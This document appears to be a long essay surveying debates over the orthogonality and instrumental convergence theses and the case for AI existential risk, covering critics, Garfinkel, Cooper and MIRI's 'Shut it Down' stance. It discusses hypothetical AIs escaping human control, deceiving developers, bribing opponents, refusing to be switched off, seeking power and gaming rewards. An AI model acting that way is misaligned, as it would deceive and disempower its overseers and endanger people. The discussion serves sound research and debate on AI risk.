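Häggström concluded that both theses were open to criticism but that the criticisms were "far from conclusive". He also wanted to show how tentative the theses were, and he called for more rigorous foundations. In the paper's introduction, which he also posted on his blog, he wrote that they give predictions "not about what will happen, but about what might plausibly happen". He added that they were almost the only theoretical framework available, so part of their success may be due to a lack of competition.

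### If there are moral facts

Some moral realists think a superintelligence would discover morality much as it discovers mathematics. It would have to know a lot of mathematics to take over the world, and mathematical facts aren't physical things it could observe. They think it would be odd if it could work out those facts but not moral ones. They conclude that once it saw that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, it would stop making paperclips. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues more cautiously that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values.

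The comparison with mathematics is a serious problem for one argument for orthogonality. If the huge number of possible minds shows that some of them want only paperclips, it should also show that some of them think 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that the number of minds, taken alone, supports only a very weak version of the thesis. But a machine that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 will make mistakes in other work, such as ordering the wrong amount of steel, and wanting only paperclips need not cause such mistakes.

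Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, pointed out that moral realism isn't enough to make the machine good. It must also be true that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral facts, and that anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. He called these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The last, a form of internalism, is the hardest to establish. Even *Against Coercion* says that moral agents can break moral laws but not physical laws. If they can break moral laws knowingly, knowing morality does not guarantee good behaviour.

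Philosophers are divided on these views. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle a philosophical question, but this one suggests that nobody should rely heavily on both views being true.

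Dung then argues that even a strong internalism would not help. Internalists usually allow that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and feel no wish to behave well, but they say that such a person isn't making sincere moral judgements. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which, Dung remarks, is "not comforting". His reply works against internalism as most philosophers understand it. It doesn't refute the bolder view that moral facts motivate every mind able to think about them, but defenders of that view have to explain how those facts would motivate a program that computes only which action leads to more paperclips.

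### Could it think again?

Humans sometimes question their goals, and a superintelligence should be better at this than they are. Müller and Cannon (2021) based an objection on this point in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, arguing that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine that escapes human control has general intelligence, which includes thinking about ethics, while the machine that can have any goal has only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal it has. They imagined a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. Defenders of the standard case expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon asked why it should never realise that killing everyone is bad.

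Häggström answered that the machine could consider the idea. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the idea is false, and intelligent agents are good at avoiding false beliefs. If it means "increases suffering", the machine may accept the idea and not care. A paperclip machine that considers preserving ecosystems instead would likewise judge the change by the number of paperclips, and would usually keep its goal.

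He gave an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first machine switches its goal to preserving ecosystems. The first machine accepts for the sake of the paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argued that such bargaining might lead AIs in a highly competitive world to nearly the same goals. They did not think this made AI safer, and there is no obvious reason why goals that impress other AIs should be good for people.

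The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why a brilliant machine couldn't outgrow its goal of making paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its final goal had never been simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this reply was slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges the same assumption. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. One can answer that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to drop it. But even if the paper's objection succeeds, it shows only that the machine could rationally change its goal, not that it would have any reason to choose a kinder one.

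A morally perfect superintelligence might not spare humanity either. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, the machine would have reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström points out that Bostrom discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggested that, if people can still choose the machine's values, they might compromise by devoting almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for themselves.

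Häggström concludes that the risk from AI is lower if the Tall Order might be true, but not zero. Someone who gave it a 25 per cent chance, and thought that the true morality had room for humans, should lower a 20 per cent estimate of the risk to 15 per cent.

### Attacks on the weak thesis

Some critics think that intelligence and goals are not independent even in the limited way that the weak form requires. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), paperclip scenarios are "highly unrealistic" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This may be true of animals, but the thesis also covers machines that did not evolve. Evolved values also need not be kind, since cats have them and still kill mice.

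*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) presents data as a challenge to orthogonality. It argues that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. Evidence about existing systems can support a claim about what is likely, but it can't refute the thesis, because a senseless machine would still be possible however many sensible ones existed. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly suggests that learning morality and learning about the world depend on each other. Dung notes that this is, strictly speaking, compatible with orthogonality, although it would undermine the case for AI risk if it made good goals very likely.

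Dung finds some support for the thesis in how people train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that someone else has specified, and it can become excellent at this for almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

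Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, made a more thorough attack. Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, rejected both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view that all agents' goals converge as they become more intelligent. She thinks that intelligence changes an agent's values without giving every agent the same ones. Most of her arguments are against the strong form, but some also cast doubt on the weak one:

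- Other agents can exploit a mind with inconsistent preferences, so very inconsistent values may limit how intelligent a mind can be.
- Goals depend on an agent's picture of the world, which changes as it learns. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into a new picture, and some may not fit a realistic one at all.
- Beliefs and values are hard to separate. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and mind it a little, or think it unlikely and mind it a lot.

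The argument from consistency rules out inconsistent goals but not cruel ones, since "make as many paperclips as possible" is perfectly consistent. Changes in an agent's picture of the world could rule out more goals. A machine with the goal of saving souls might find nothing in physics that counts as a soul, but a machine with the goal of making paperclips could probably keep making them after learning quantum mechanics. The umbrella example shows that behaviour doesn't reveal exactly what an agent values, but a machine that is turning the world into paperclips is dangerous whichever values we attribute to it.

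Taylor's view could still threaten the weak thesis if intelligence affects values strongly enough. She roughly guessed that the relationship is only 3 degrees away from full convergence, although she said it was unclear what question the guess answered. If it is anywhere near right, "more or less any final goal" is an exaggeration. She did not conclude that superintelligence would be good. Wei Dai, who commented on the post, thought that making AI safe was as important as ever if superintelligences could end up with different values, only some of them acceptable to humans.

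Other critics also grant the weak thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes how people use the idea but accepts this kind of argument as a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks AI is guaranteed to be moral. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* agrees that intelligence does not imply human morality and that weird minds are possible. It denies only that a mind that keeps improving itself would stay tied to a crude goal left over from training.

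The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis in a discussion on Arbital. Yudkowsky asked whether a paperclip machine could be, say, 95 per cent as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99 per cent confidence was far too high even if the machine had to be only 50 per cent as efficient, though he would then call the thesis "very likely". He did not find his doubts reassuring, because he thought that if some goals turned out to be impossible for a powerful AI, human values were much more likely to be among them than paperclips.

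## Second view: the theses are too weak for the conclusions drawn from them

Many critics of the case for AI risk don't dispute the orthogonality thesis but object to how people use it. Some people argue that AI will probably be disastrous because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A sceptic can accept the premise and still expect AI to go well.

Philosophers call this sort of move a motte-and-bailey, after a kind of medieval castle where people lived in a pleasant but hard-to-defend courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a cramped tower on a mound (the motte) when enemies came. In an argument, someone relies on a bold claim most of the time, defends a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the challenger has gone. The modest claim may well be true, but defending it doesn't support the bold one. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because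 in a large movement some people can make the bold claim while others defend the modest one.

### One defensible claim and two bolder ones

Sasha Cooper made this charge in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Cooper thought that people in the movement slid between three claims:

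- The motte is that almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- The inner bailey is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, so caution is wise.
- The outer bailey is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so AI is extremely unlikely to have goals that people can live with.

Cooper found the inner bailey plausible but thought that Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers gave almost no evidence for it. The name "orthogonality" added to the problem by suggesting the outer bailey, since the most popular answers in two discussions on a statistics website took "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Cooper also thought that Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" sounded as if a highly intelligent agent were about equally likely to have any goal. Steven Byrnes, who is pessimistic about AI, replied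 that this was unfair, because a constraint limits what is possible. Byrnes is right about what "constraint" means, but Cooper was objecting to how people read it.

It is hard to establish how people read the thesis. In one of Cooper's polls, 14 of 16 people said it implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These polls are too small and conflicting to support a precise estimate, and Cooper guessed only that somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who knew the thesis had the stronger reading in mind.

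Published examples of the stronger reading are better evidence. Cooper quotes a paper by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and others that describes a superintelligence's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom for this. Sandberg was Bostrom's colleague at FHI, so the stronger reading also occurred among people who knew Bostrom.

Even the stronger claim, that an AI's intelligence tells you nothing about its goals, would not by itself make disaster likely. A car's top speed tells you almost nothing about where it is going, yet most cars go where their drivers want. Developers could likewise choose an AI's goals well nearly every time. To conclude that disaster is likely, one must also assume that an AI's goals will be more or less a random draw from an enormous range, of which only a tiny part is safe. Byrnes accepted something like independence between intelligence and goals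 across all possible intelligent programs, but rejected this further assumption.

He also doubted that many people rested the case on orthogonality alone, and named seven well-known writers and speakers, including Bostrom, who also use other arguments. Another commenter offered Yudkowsky as a counterexample. In a message to the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky had listed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem. The commenter objected that this showed only that AI might have bad goals, but had not seen Yudkowsky's next sentence, which introduced further reasons why the problem might be hard. Another reader admitted believing, until reading Cooper's post, that orthogonality was the main reason researchers were worried. The charge of relying on orthogonality alone seems to fit part of Yudkowsky's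 audience better than Yudkowsky himself.

Cooper listed several ways in which high intelligence and acceptable goals could go together. The most important is that nearly all developers want an AI that doesn't kill people, and giving it such goals may not be much harder than giving it any others. Another is that the easiest way to build a powerful AI may be to copy an evolved brain, which would bring roughly familiar motives. Cooper did not claim that any of this was likely. One reply was that developers would have to get the goals almost perfectly right on the first attempt, because any remaining error could be fatal. That may be true, but it is a new premise and much more controversial than orthogonality.

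### Possibility and probability in *Superintelligence*

In 2024 a critic made a similar charge against Bostrom himself. The critic, who had changed career partly because of *Superintelligence*, now thought that on the most straightforward reading of chapters 7 and 8, Bostrom moves from "AI could have bad goals" to "AI probably will". The critic saw no other reason to mention so weak a thesis. A defender answered that Bostrom meant the thesis to be obvious, and included it because some readers assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent and he needed to correct that assumption before continuing.

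The book's wording mostly supports the defender. Chapter 6 ends with a warning that "could" is different from "would". Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis only to repeat his 2012 warning against blithely assuming that a superintelligence will have benevolent values. He then claims separately that a superintelligence devoted to the digits of pi is "no less possible" than a benevolent one and "in fact technically a lot easier" to build. From this he infers that the first superintelligence "may" have some such goal, "absent a special effort". This inference rests on how easy pointless goals are to build and concludes only "may", so it isn't the fallacy the critic described.

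The passage does rely heavily on the claim about ease. In 2012 Bostrom wrote "probably technically easier", and the book states the claim more strongly without offering evidence for the change in that passage. The defender didn't believe the claim either. Even if it is true, it matters only if developers often end up with an easy goal instead of the one they wanted.

Other passages support the critic more strongly. The introduction to chapter 7 describes intelligence and final goals as "independent variables", with "some caveats", and a reader who knows any statistics will take that as the outer bailey. In chapter 6, before introducing either thesis, Bostrom claims that a superintelligence "would likely" rearrange the earth's resources to suit its goals, at least if it has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Those two conditions are easy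 to forget, and they exclude most of what optimists expect. The defender agreed that Bostrom should have disowned the fallacy explicitly and deserved part of the blame for misreadings.

Like Betz's outline, a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) makes a stronger claim than the book does. It says a superintelligence would seek unlimited resources "no matter what its final goals". Worded this way, the argument seems to need no premise about which goals AIs will have.

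The critic also objected that the thesis is trivial only because of how Bostrom defines intelligence. The critic argued that real AIs get their skills from training data, and that some goals are harder to instil than others because the relevant data are scarce. Someone replied that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned without any human data. The defender accepted that current methods make some goals harder to produce, but thought this was compatible with orthogonality. That seems right, and it also shows that we can infer little from the thesis about any particular way of building AI.

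### Müller and Cannon's two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon complained about a shift in the meaning of a word, where Cooper had complained about a shift in the strength of a claim. They reconstructed the standard case for AI risk like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which they take to include the extinction of humanity.

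They accept both premises, as long as "intelligence" can mean something different in each. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because it requires the word to mean the same thing in both.

The premise about control (1) requires general intelligence. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they aren't dangerous because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to think about bribing its opponent or securing its electricity supply. Müller and Cannon call this a change of frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. An AI would have to think like the general to escape human control.

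The premise about goals (2) needs only the foot soldier's kind of intelligence, which finds means to an end and never questions the end.

They then tried using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general, the premise about goals becomes doubtful, because such a mind should be able to question its goals. If it is instrumental, the premise about control becomes doubtful, because a Go system that can't change its frame will only play Go. A system that can change its frame is hardly just instrumental any more, and they see no reason why it wouldn't question its goal too.

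Müller and Cannon listed fourteen thoughts that their imaginary Go program might have. On the standard view, it could have the first four, which help it to win, but not the other ten, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They thought any line between the two groups was arbitrary.

Häggström replied that the machine could have such thoughts and not care, and a reader of the paper offered a thought experiment that made this easier to imagine. Suppose you know for certain that you and everyone you love are in secret prisons, and that the world around you is a simulation in which nobody else is conscious. Somewhere in the simulation, a game of Go is being played. If white wins, everyone goes free, and if black wins, everyone suffers forever. You would bribe the black player to lose, and you would not let anybody switch you off before the game ended. If the simulated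 people told you that bribery was dishonourable, you would understand them and carry on. A machine that cared only about Go would behave the same way without having to believe the story.

Müller and Cannon considered two additions that might save the standard argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would make reflecting on goals pointless. They said that anyone who relies on relativism should argue for it openly. But the argument doesn't need it, since a machine could ignore moral facts even if they exist. The second is that a superintelligence might know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They thought this would make orthogonality unnecessary. That looks like a mistake, because a machine that knows what is right and makes paperclips anyway is one of the combinations that orthogonality allows.

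Their own example suggests how to repair the argument. The general changes her mind about which battles to fight, but she never considers helping the other side win. She can change frames as widely as she likes while her final goal stays fixed. So in both premises "intelligence" can mean skill at finding effective means to one's final goals in almost any area of life, including dropping intermediate goals that no longer help. An AI with far more of this skill than humans could escape their control, and it could have more or less any final goal. Therefore an AI could escape human control while having a goal that leads it to kill everyone.

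This version uses one meaning throughout, but its conclusion is only about what is possible. Müller and Cannon's worry can then be restated as a point about likelihood. If the training that gives an AI such broad skill usually also makes it reconsider its goals as thoughtful humans do, superintelligent paperclip machines might be possible but very rare. (The AI might also end up with worse goals, or take millions of years to reconsider them.) The same reader pointed out that Müller and Cannon's premise about control says that AI "would" escape it, whereas most people who worry about AI say only that it could. Müller and Cannon ended their paper by saying that they might be wrong and that the subject was worth investigating because so much was at stake.

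### Garfinkel's search for the full argument

Cooper and the critics of *Superintelligence* argued about what a few texts imply. In his London talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the FHI researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) was struck by how little had been published to make the case that an AI accident could derail civilisation. That case consisted mainly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, plus a handful of shorter pieces. Eight years earlier, before Bostrom's book existed, Goertzel had complained that the argument was missing. By 2018 it was available to read, but hardly anyone had gone through it point by point and written down where it failed.

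*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a response by someone worried about AI, agreed that the arguments had no good critics. Prominent machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought them so obviously misguided that they didn't spend time on them. This helps explain the lack of good criticism, but it also means that the arguments' survival was little evidence that they were right.

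Garfinkel thought the standard stories described AI development backwards. In his version of the paperclip story, a factory owner finds a finished superintelligence on his doorstep, writes "maximize paperclip production" on a piece of paper, and puts it in the slot for the system's goal. But machine-learning researchers usually start with a system that can do nothing useful, and its abilities and something like goals develop together as they give it feedback.

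He gave a more realistic example in an interview with Howie Lempel, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020). A company trains a robot to clean houses by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot throws out dusty valuables and rips open sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. The company would notice this long before the robot was superintelligent, and could not sell it until somebody found a better way to give it goals. On this view, developers have to get better at giving AI goals to build useful AI at all, and are not simply racing to solve the problem before a deadline.

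When Lempel asked about AIs whose work is harder to judge, Garfinkel agreed that developers might gradually give such an AI terrible goals without noticing. This is a big concession, because it would be much harder to tell whether a superintelligence's plan for a city was good than whether a sofa was torn.

He also criticised the inference from "most possible designs would be dangerous" to "the design people build will be dangerous". Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If it has 100 windows, only one arrangement out of about 10<sup>30</sup> has them all closed, and that is the one engineers choose. The example isn't very reassuring about AI, though, because engineers already know how to close a window, and it doesn't show that they know how to make an AI safe.

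Garfinkel estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. He still thought that a plausible but unproven case was enough to put such work well above most alternatives.

### A conclusion that outlived its premises

At the end of his talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons change, its members may be starting from the conclusion and looking for arguments to support it.

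Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, written while he was at FHI, traced such a change. He found three features in the argument of *Superintelligence*. The danger comes from the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, AI's abilities make a sudden jump, and a catastrophe is likely. The last of these depends on the jump in several ways:

- Without a jump, one AI is much less likely to get far enough ahead of all the others to do as it likes.
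- Developers could learn from the mistakes of weaker AIs before they built stronger ones.
- Some of those weaker AIs would presumably try to deceive people and fail, which would give warning of a treacherous turn.

Later writers dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI progress. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that even if progress is gradual, AIs with slightly wrong goals could spread through the economy until human values no longer had much influence on the future. They did not seem to take a position on whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value. Adamczewski noted that these arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that the dangers unrelated to AI's goals were rarely existential in scale.

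*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* answers that this was only a loss of confidence in a sudden jump, not a complete change of assumptions. A commenter on Adamczewski's work similarly argued that people may think a jump is less likely than not and still want to prepare for it. Both replies reasonably defend working on the problem. But if the claim that catastrophe is likely rested on the jump, people who now think a jump unlikely need other support for that claim.

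A gradual takeoff leaves time for corrections, but people may not use it. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents in which every country argues about what to do, some ban AI research, and others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will be easier to fix. An AI with slightly wrong goals might also be so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. These scenarios are sensible starting points for a new argument, which would be more about politics and business than about the nature of intelligence.

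In a 2020 online question-and-answer session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier many effective altruists had thought the risk was very high and that advanced AI would probably arrive suddenly. Views had since become more relaxed, although he could think of little new evidence to explain the change. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have been made a decade earlier, and some of them were. He concluded that the community must have made a mistake in its reasoning at some point, either before the change or after it.

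Others disputed his account. One participant thought hardly anyone he knew had changed their minds, and that the average view had shifted because newcomers held different views. Wei Dai said that he and others on LessWrong had noticed problems with the classic arguments long before. If they are right, there was less drift than Garfinkel remembered, though the best-known version of the argument still contained a premise that many of its supporters no longer held.

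### Recent surveys by philosophers

Philosophers who survey the field now tend to state the conditions openly. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an argument that, "under certain assumptions", advanced AIs are likely to seek power in dangerous ways. They ask separately whether AIs would seek power, whether they would get it, and whether a catastrophe would follow.

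Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how badly an AI would want power. A state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, because it may value the welfare of people in other countries at least a little. An AI might likewise want some power, but not enough to exterminate anyone. The comparison holds only if the AI cares about people at least a little, and whether it would is the original question about goals. Still, the comparison shows that having a reason to seek power does not by itself imply that an AI will kill everyone.

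A commenter on Cooper's post had similar doubts and pointed out that AlphaZero uses whatever computing power people give it but never tries to get more. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because AlphaZero has no model of the world beyond the board.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the arguments of the opposing side. This is useful, but refuting a bad reason for optimism gives no reason to think that disaster is likely.

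### What "disaster is likely" still needs

Someone who accepts both of Bostrom's theses still needs roughly the following premises to conclude that AI will probably be disastrous. Each premise assumes that those above it are true.

1. People will build AI that is capable enough to overpower humanity.
2. It will pursue lasting goals in the world, instead of only answering questions or carrying out limited tasks.
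3. The methods that developers actually use will give it goals that leave no room for human beings if it pursues them fully.
4. Developers will not discover this in time, or will discover it and use the AI anyway.
5. In the AI's actual situation, taking power from people will serve its goals better than cooperating with them, by enough to outweigh any value it places on their welfare.
6. It will succeed, because it is far ahead of every rival or because the other AIs don't stop it.
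7. The result will be human extinction or something about as bad.

The orthogonality thesis shows only that the premise about goals (3) could be true. The instrumental convergence thesis gives some support to the premise about taking power (5), for many goals and many situations. Neither thesis supports the other five premises, and researchers have since looked for theorems and experiments that would supply some of the missing support.

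If each of the seven premises has a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of disaster by this route is about 48 per cent (0.9<sup>7</sup>). At 80 per cent each, it is about 21 per cent. For disaster to be more likely than not, their probabilities must average about 91 per cent.

These figures can also mislead in the other direction, because the premises support one another. For instance, an AI able to overpower humanity is probably also good at hiding its goals from developers, so a person who accepts the premise about capability (1) should be more willing to accept the one about detection (4). Disaster could also come gradually, as in Christiano and Grace's version, where no single AI has to defeat anyone. But someone would still have to show that people are likely to keep handing over control after seeing where it leads.

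## Third view: academic caution understated the danger

People at MIRI mostly accept the seven premises needed to get from Bostrom's theses to "disaster is likely", so the need for these premises doesn't reassure them. On their view, writers who left such premises out, or softened them with a "may", could write only true sentences and still give readers far too mild an idea of the danger. MIRI also says that many people who speak cautiously in public believe something much worse in private.

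### Five theses with advice attached

MIRI had a formal version of its own. In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky made five claims about what he called "purely factual questions":

- Intelligence explosion: a smart enough AI can make large gains quickly, for instance by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time. It will become extremely intelligent before it runs out of quick improvements.
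- Orthogonality: much as in Bostrom's paper, though Yudkowsky rested it on the huge number of possible minds.
- Convergent instrumental goals: also much as in Bostrom's paper, except that Yudkowsky wrote of "most" final goals instead of "a wide range".
- Complexity of value: even an idealised account of what people want would take a long computer program to write down.
- Fragility of value: getting an AI's goals 90 per cent right does not secure 90 per cent of the value. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number, which won't reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to him.

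He thought these theses implied two lemmas. One, which he called "indirect normativity", is that giving a self-improving AI a collection of nice-sounding goals will lead to a bad outcome. For example, an AI told to make people happy would turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. He thought the AI should instead work out people's considered wishes for itself, much as he had proposed in 2004. The other is that a Friendly AI takes a lot more work than an unfriendly one. A crude program that rewrites itself by trial and error might start an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't keep its goals stable along the way.

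Yudkowsky then advised researchers to start on these problems early, because basic research is slow. He added that some careful project needs an advantage over its careless competitors, which would otherwise finish first.

Bostrom's 2012 paper ends with what readers should not assume, whereas Yudkowsky's list ends with things to do. The list also includes a claim about what happens by default, that nice-sounding goals "will" lead to a bad outcome. So an author can number his premises, as Goertzel had wanted, and still reach an alarming conclusion.

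The premises are easier to attack once they are listed. Yudkowsky supported the complexity thesis by arguing that a superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would almost certainly do nothing people find worthwhile. But developers don't pick goals at random, so the argument depends mostly on fragility, the claim that getting values slightly wrong is about as bad as getting them completely wrong. The phone number shows that some things are useless unless every part is right, but it is disputed whether values are like that. A cake missing one of ten ingredients is often still worth eating. Yudkowsky's better example is an alien species that shares nearly all human values but hardly gets bored. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one wonderful experience with slightly different pixels.

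In Open Philanthropy's record of the October 2013 strategy conversation, he said the list probably also needed a "context change thesis". Even if an AI behaves well in 10,000 simulations, its first action in the real world happens in different circumstances, so it can't be treated as just another trial. Becoming superintelligent would change the circumstances again. He gave the example of human brains, which evolved without high-fructose corn syrup and now have to cope with it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, answered that brains "don't go that haywire". They disagreed about how badly a change of context disrupts a system, and neither had a way to measure this for AI.

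Soares made a shorter and gentler case in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He claimed that humans have a general ability to solve problems, that AI could become much better at this than humans, that such AI would shape the future, and that it "won't be beneficial by default". He followed each claim with an opposing view and a reply. He considered the claim about shaping the future the most uncertain, though he still expected it to be clearly true.

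Soares also wrote that superintelligence would be either extremely good or extremely bad, so "not beneficial by default" is closer to "lethal by default" than it sounds. He again advised doing more safety research.

### "Shut it Down"

MIRI's advice changed completely in 2024. In 2013 Yudkowsky had described the main problem as doing research, as opposed to stopping other people. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. The theses about minds and goals hadn't changed much since 2013, but they don't cover researchers or governments, and MIRI had changed its opinion of both.

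Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained how it would argue for a halt. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the objective as "Shut it Down". Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to save up credibility instead of spending it on sounding weird. She declined for three reasons:

- Many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and hardly anyone was being blunt.
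- Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
- The measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message would motivate them.

She thought that legislators would pass strong enough laws if, and only if, they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children. The "only if" is doubtful for most laws, because governments restrict many things that nobody expects to end the world. The "only if" is more plausible for a worldwide halt to a valuable technology.

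Duleba's most serious charge was that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the "watered-down version" in public. She didn't name any of them, so outsiders can't check the claim. She also acknowledged that bluntness might get MIRI ignored or uninvited for a while, and that MIRI was very likely making some mistakes.

It isn't clear that the charge applies to the academic texts. A speaker can water down a warning by discussing a lesser danger, asking for a weak policy, or sounding less sure than he is. Bostrom wrote openly about extinction, and his 2012 paper didn't ask for any policy, so the charge could only apply to how sure he sounded. In 2010, readers gave a second-hand figure for him of about a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if AI came. If that figure is right, he wasn't hiding a belief in near-certain doom. But someone who sees a one-in-five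 chance of catastrophe is putting it very mildly when he writes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share human values, so MIRI's complaint has some force here.

### One sentence and its qualifiers

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They added that they were not exaggerating.

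The sentence still has several qualifiers, and the passage around it has more:

- Somebody has to build the thing. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that anyone will, and they write that people can still prevent it.
- It has to be a superintelligence, so the sentence doesn't cover weaker AI.
- The techniques have to resemble current ones.
- The builders have to understand AI about as poorly as people do now.
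- Death is the "default outcome", and the situation is "not hopeless".
- The claim is an extrapolation from present evidence, introduced with "we think".

All of these are conditions or statements about the evidence. The sentence has none of the words that usually weaken a claim about AI risk, such as "many", "could" and "probably". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with the sentence, wrote in *Book Review* that he would add "probably" before "dies".

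The conditions about techniques and understanding narrow the claim more than they seem to. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive decades from now, after long experience with slightly weaker systems, can accept the sentence while rejecting the title. The book doesn't rule that out. Lawfare's reviewer noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on how soon advanced AI might appear.

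Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence is already going through the process that produced Bostrom's theses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates it as the claim that superintelligence built with current techniques "causes civilisational catastrophe", which depends on four subclaims all being true. The new wording is weaker because a catastrophe can leave survivors. One of the four subclaims is that current techniques can produce a superintelligence at all. The original sentence doesn't need this because it concerns only what happens if they do, but it gives no reason to worry if they can't.

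### What hedging tells the listener

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written a few months before the book came out, Soares explained why he prefers bluntness. He argued that people pick up on social cues, so if you sound ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they will treat the belief as shameful. A feeble request has the same effect, he argued, because people wouldn't expect someone who really thought everyone was going to die to ask for annual reports.

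Soares's main evidence is a California bill, SB 1047, which by his account more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say much more about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded it had been too tame. He quoted Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. In his view, these remarks showed that politicians saw the issue as a dispute about an ordinary industry and had missed the point about extinction.

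The remarks are weak evidence about the bill, since neither man had a vote on it and people who believe in the danger can also worry about China. Soares conceded that he and his friend had each taken the episode as support for what they already thought.

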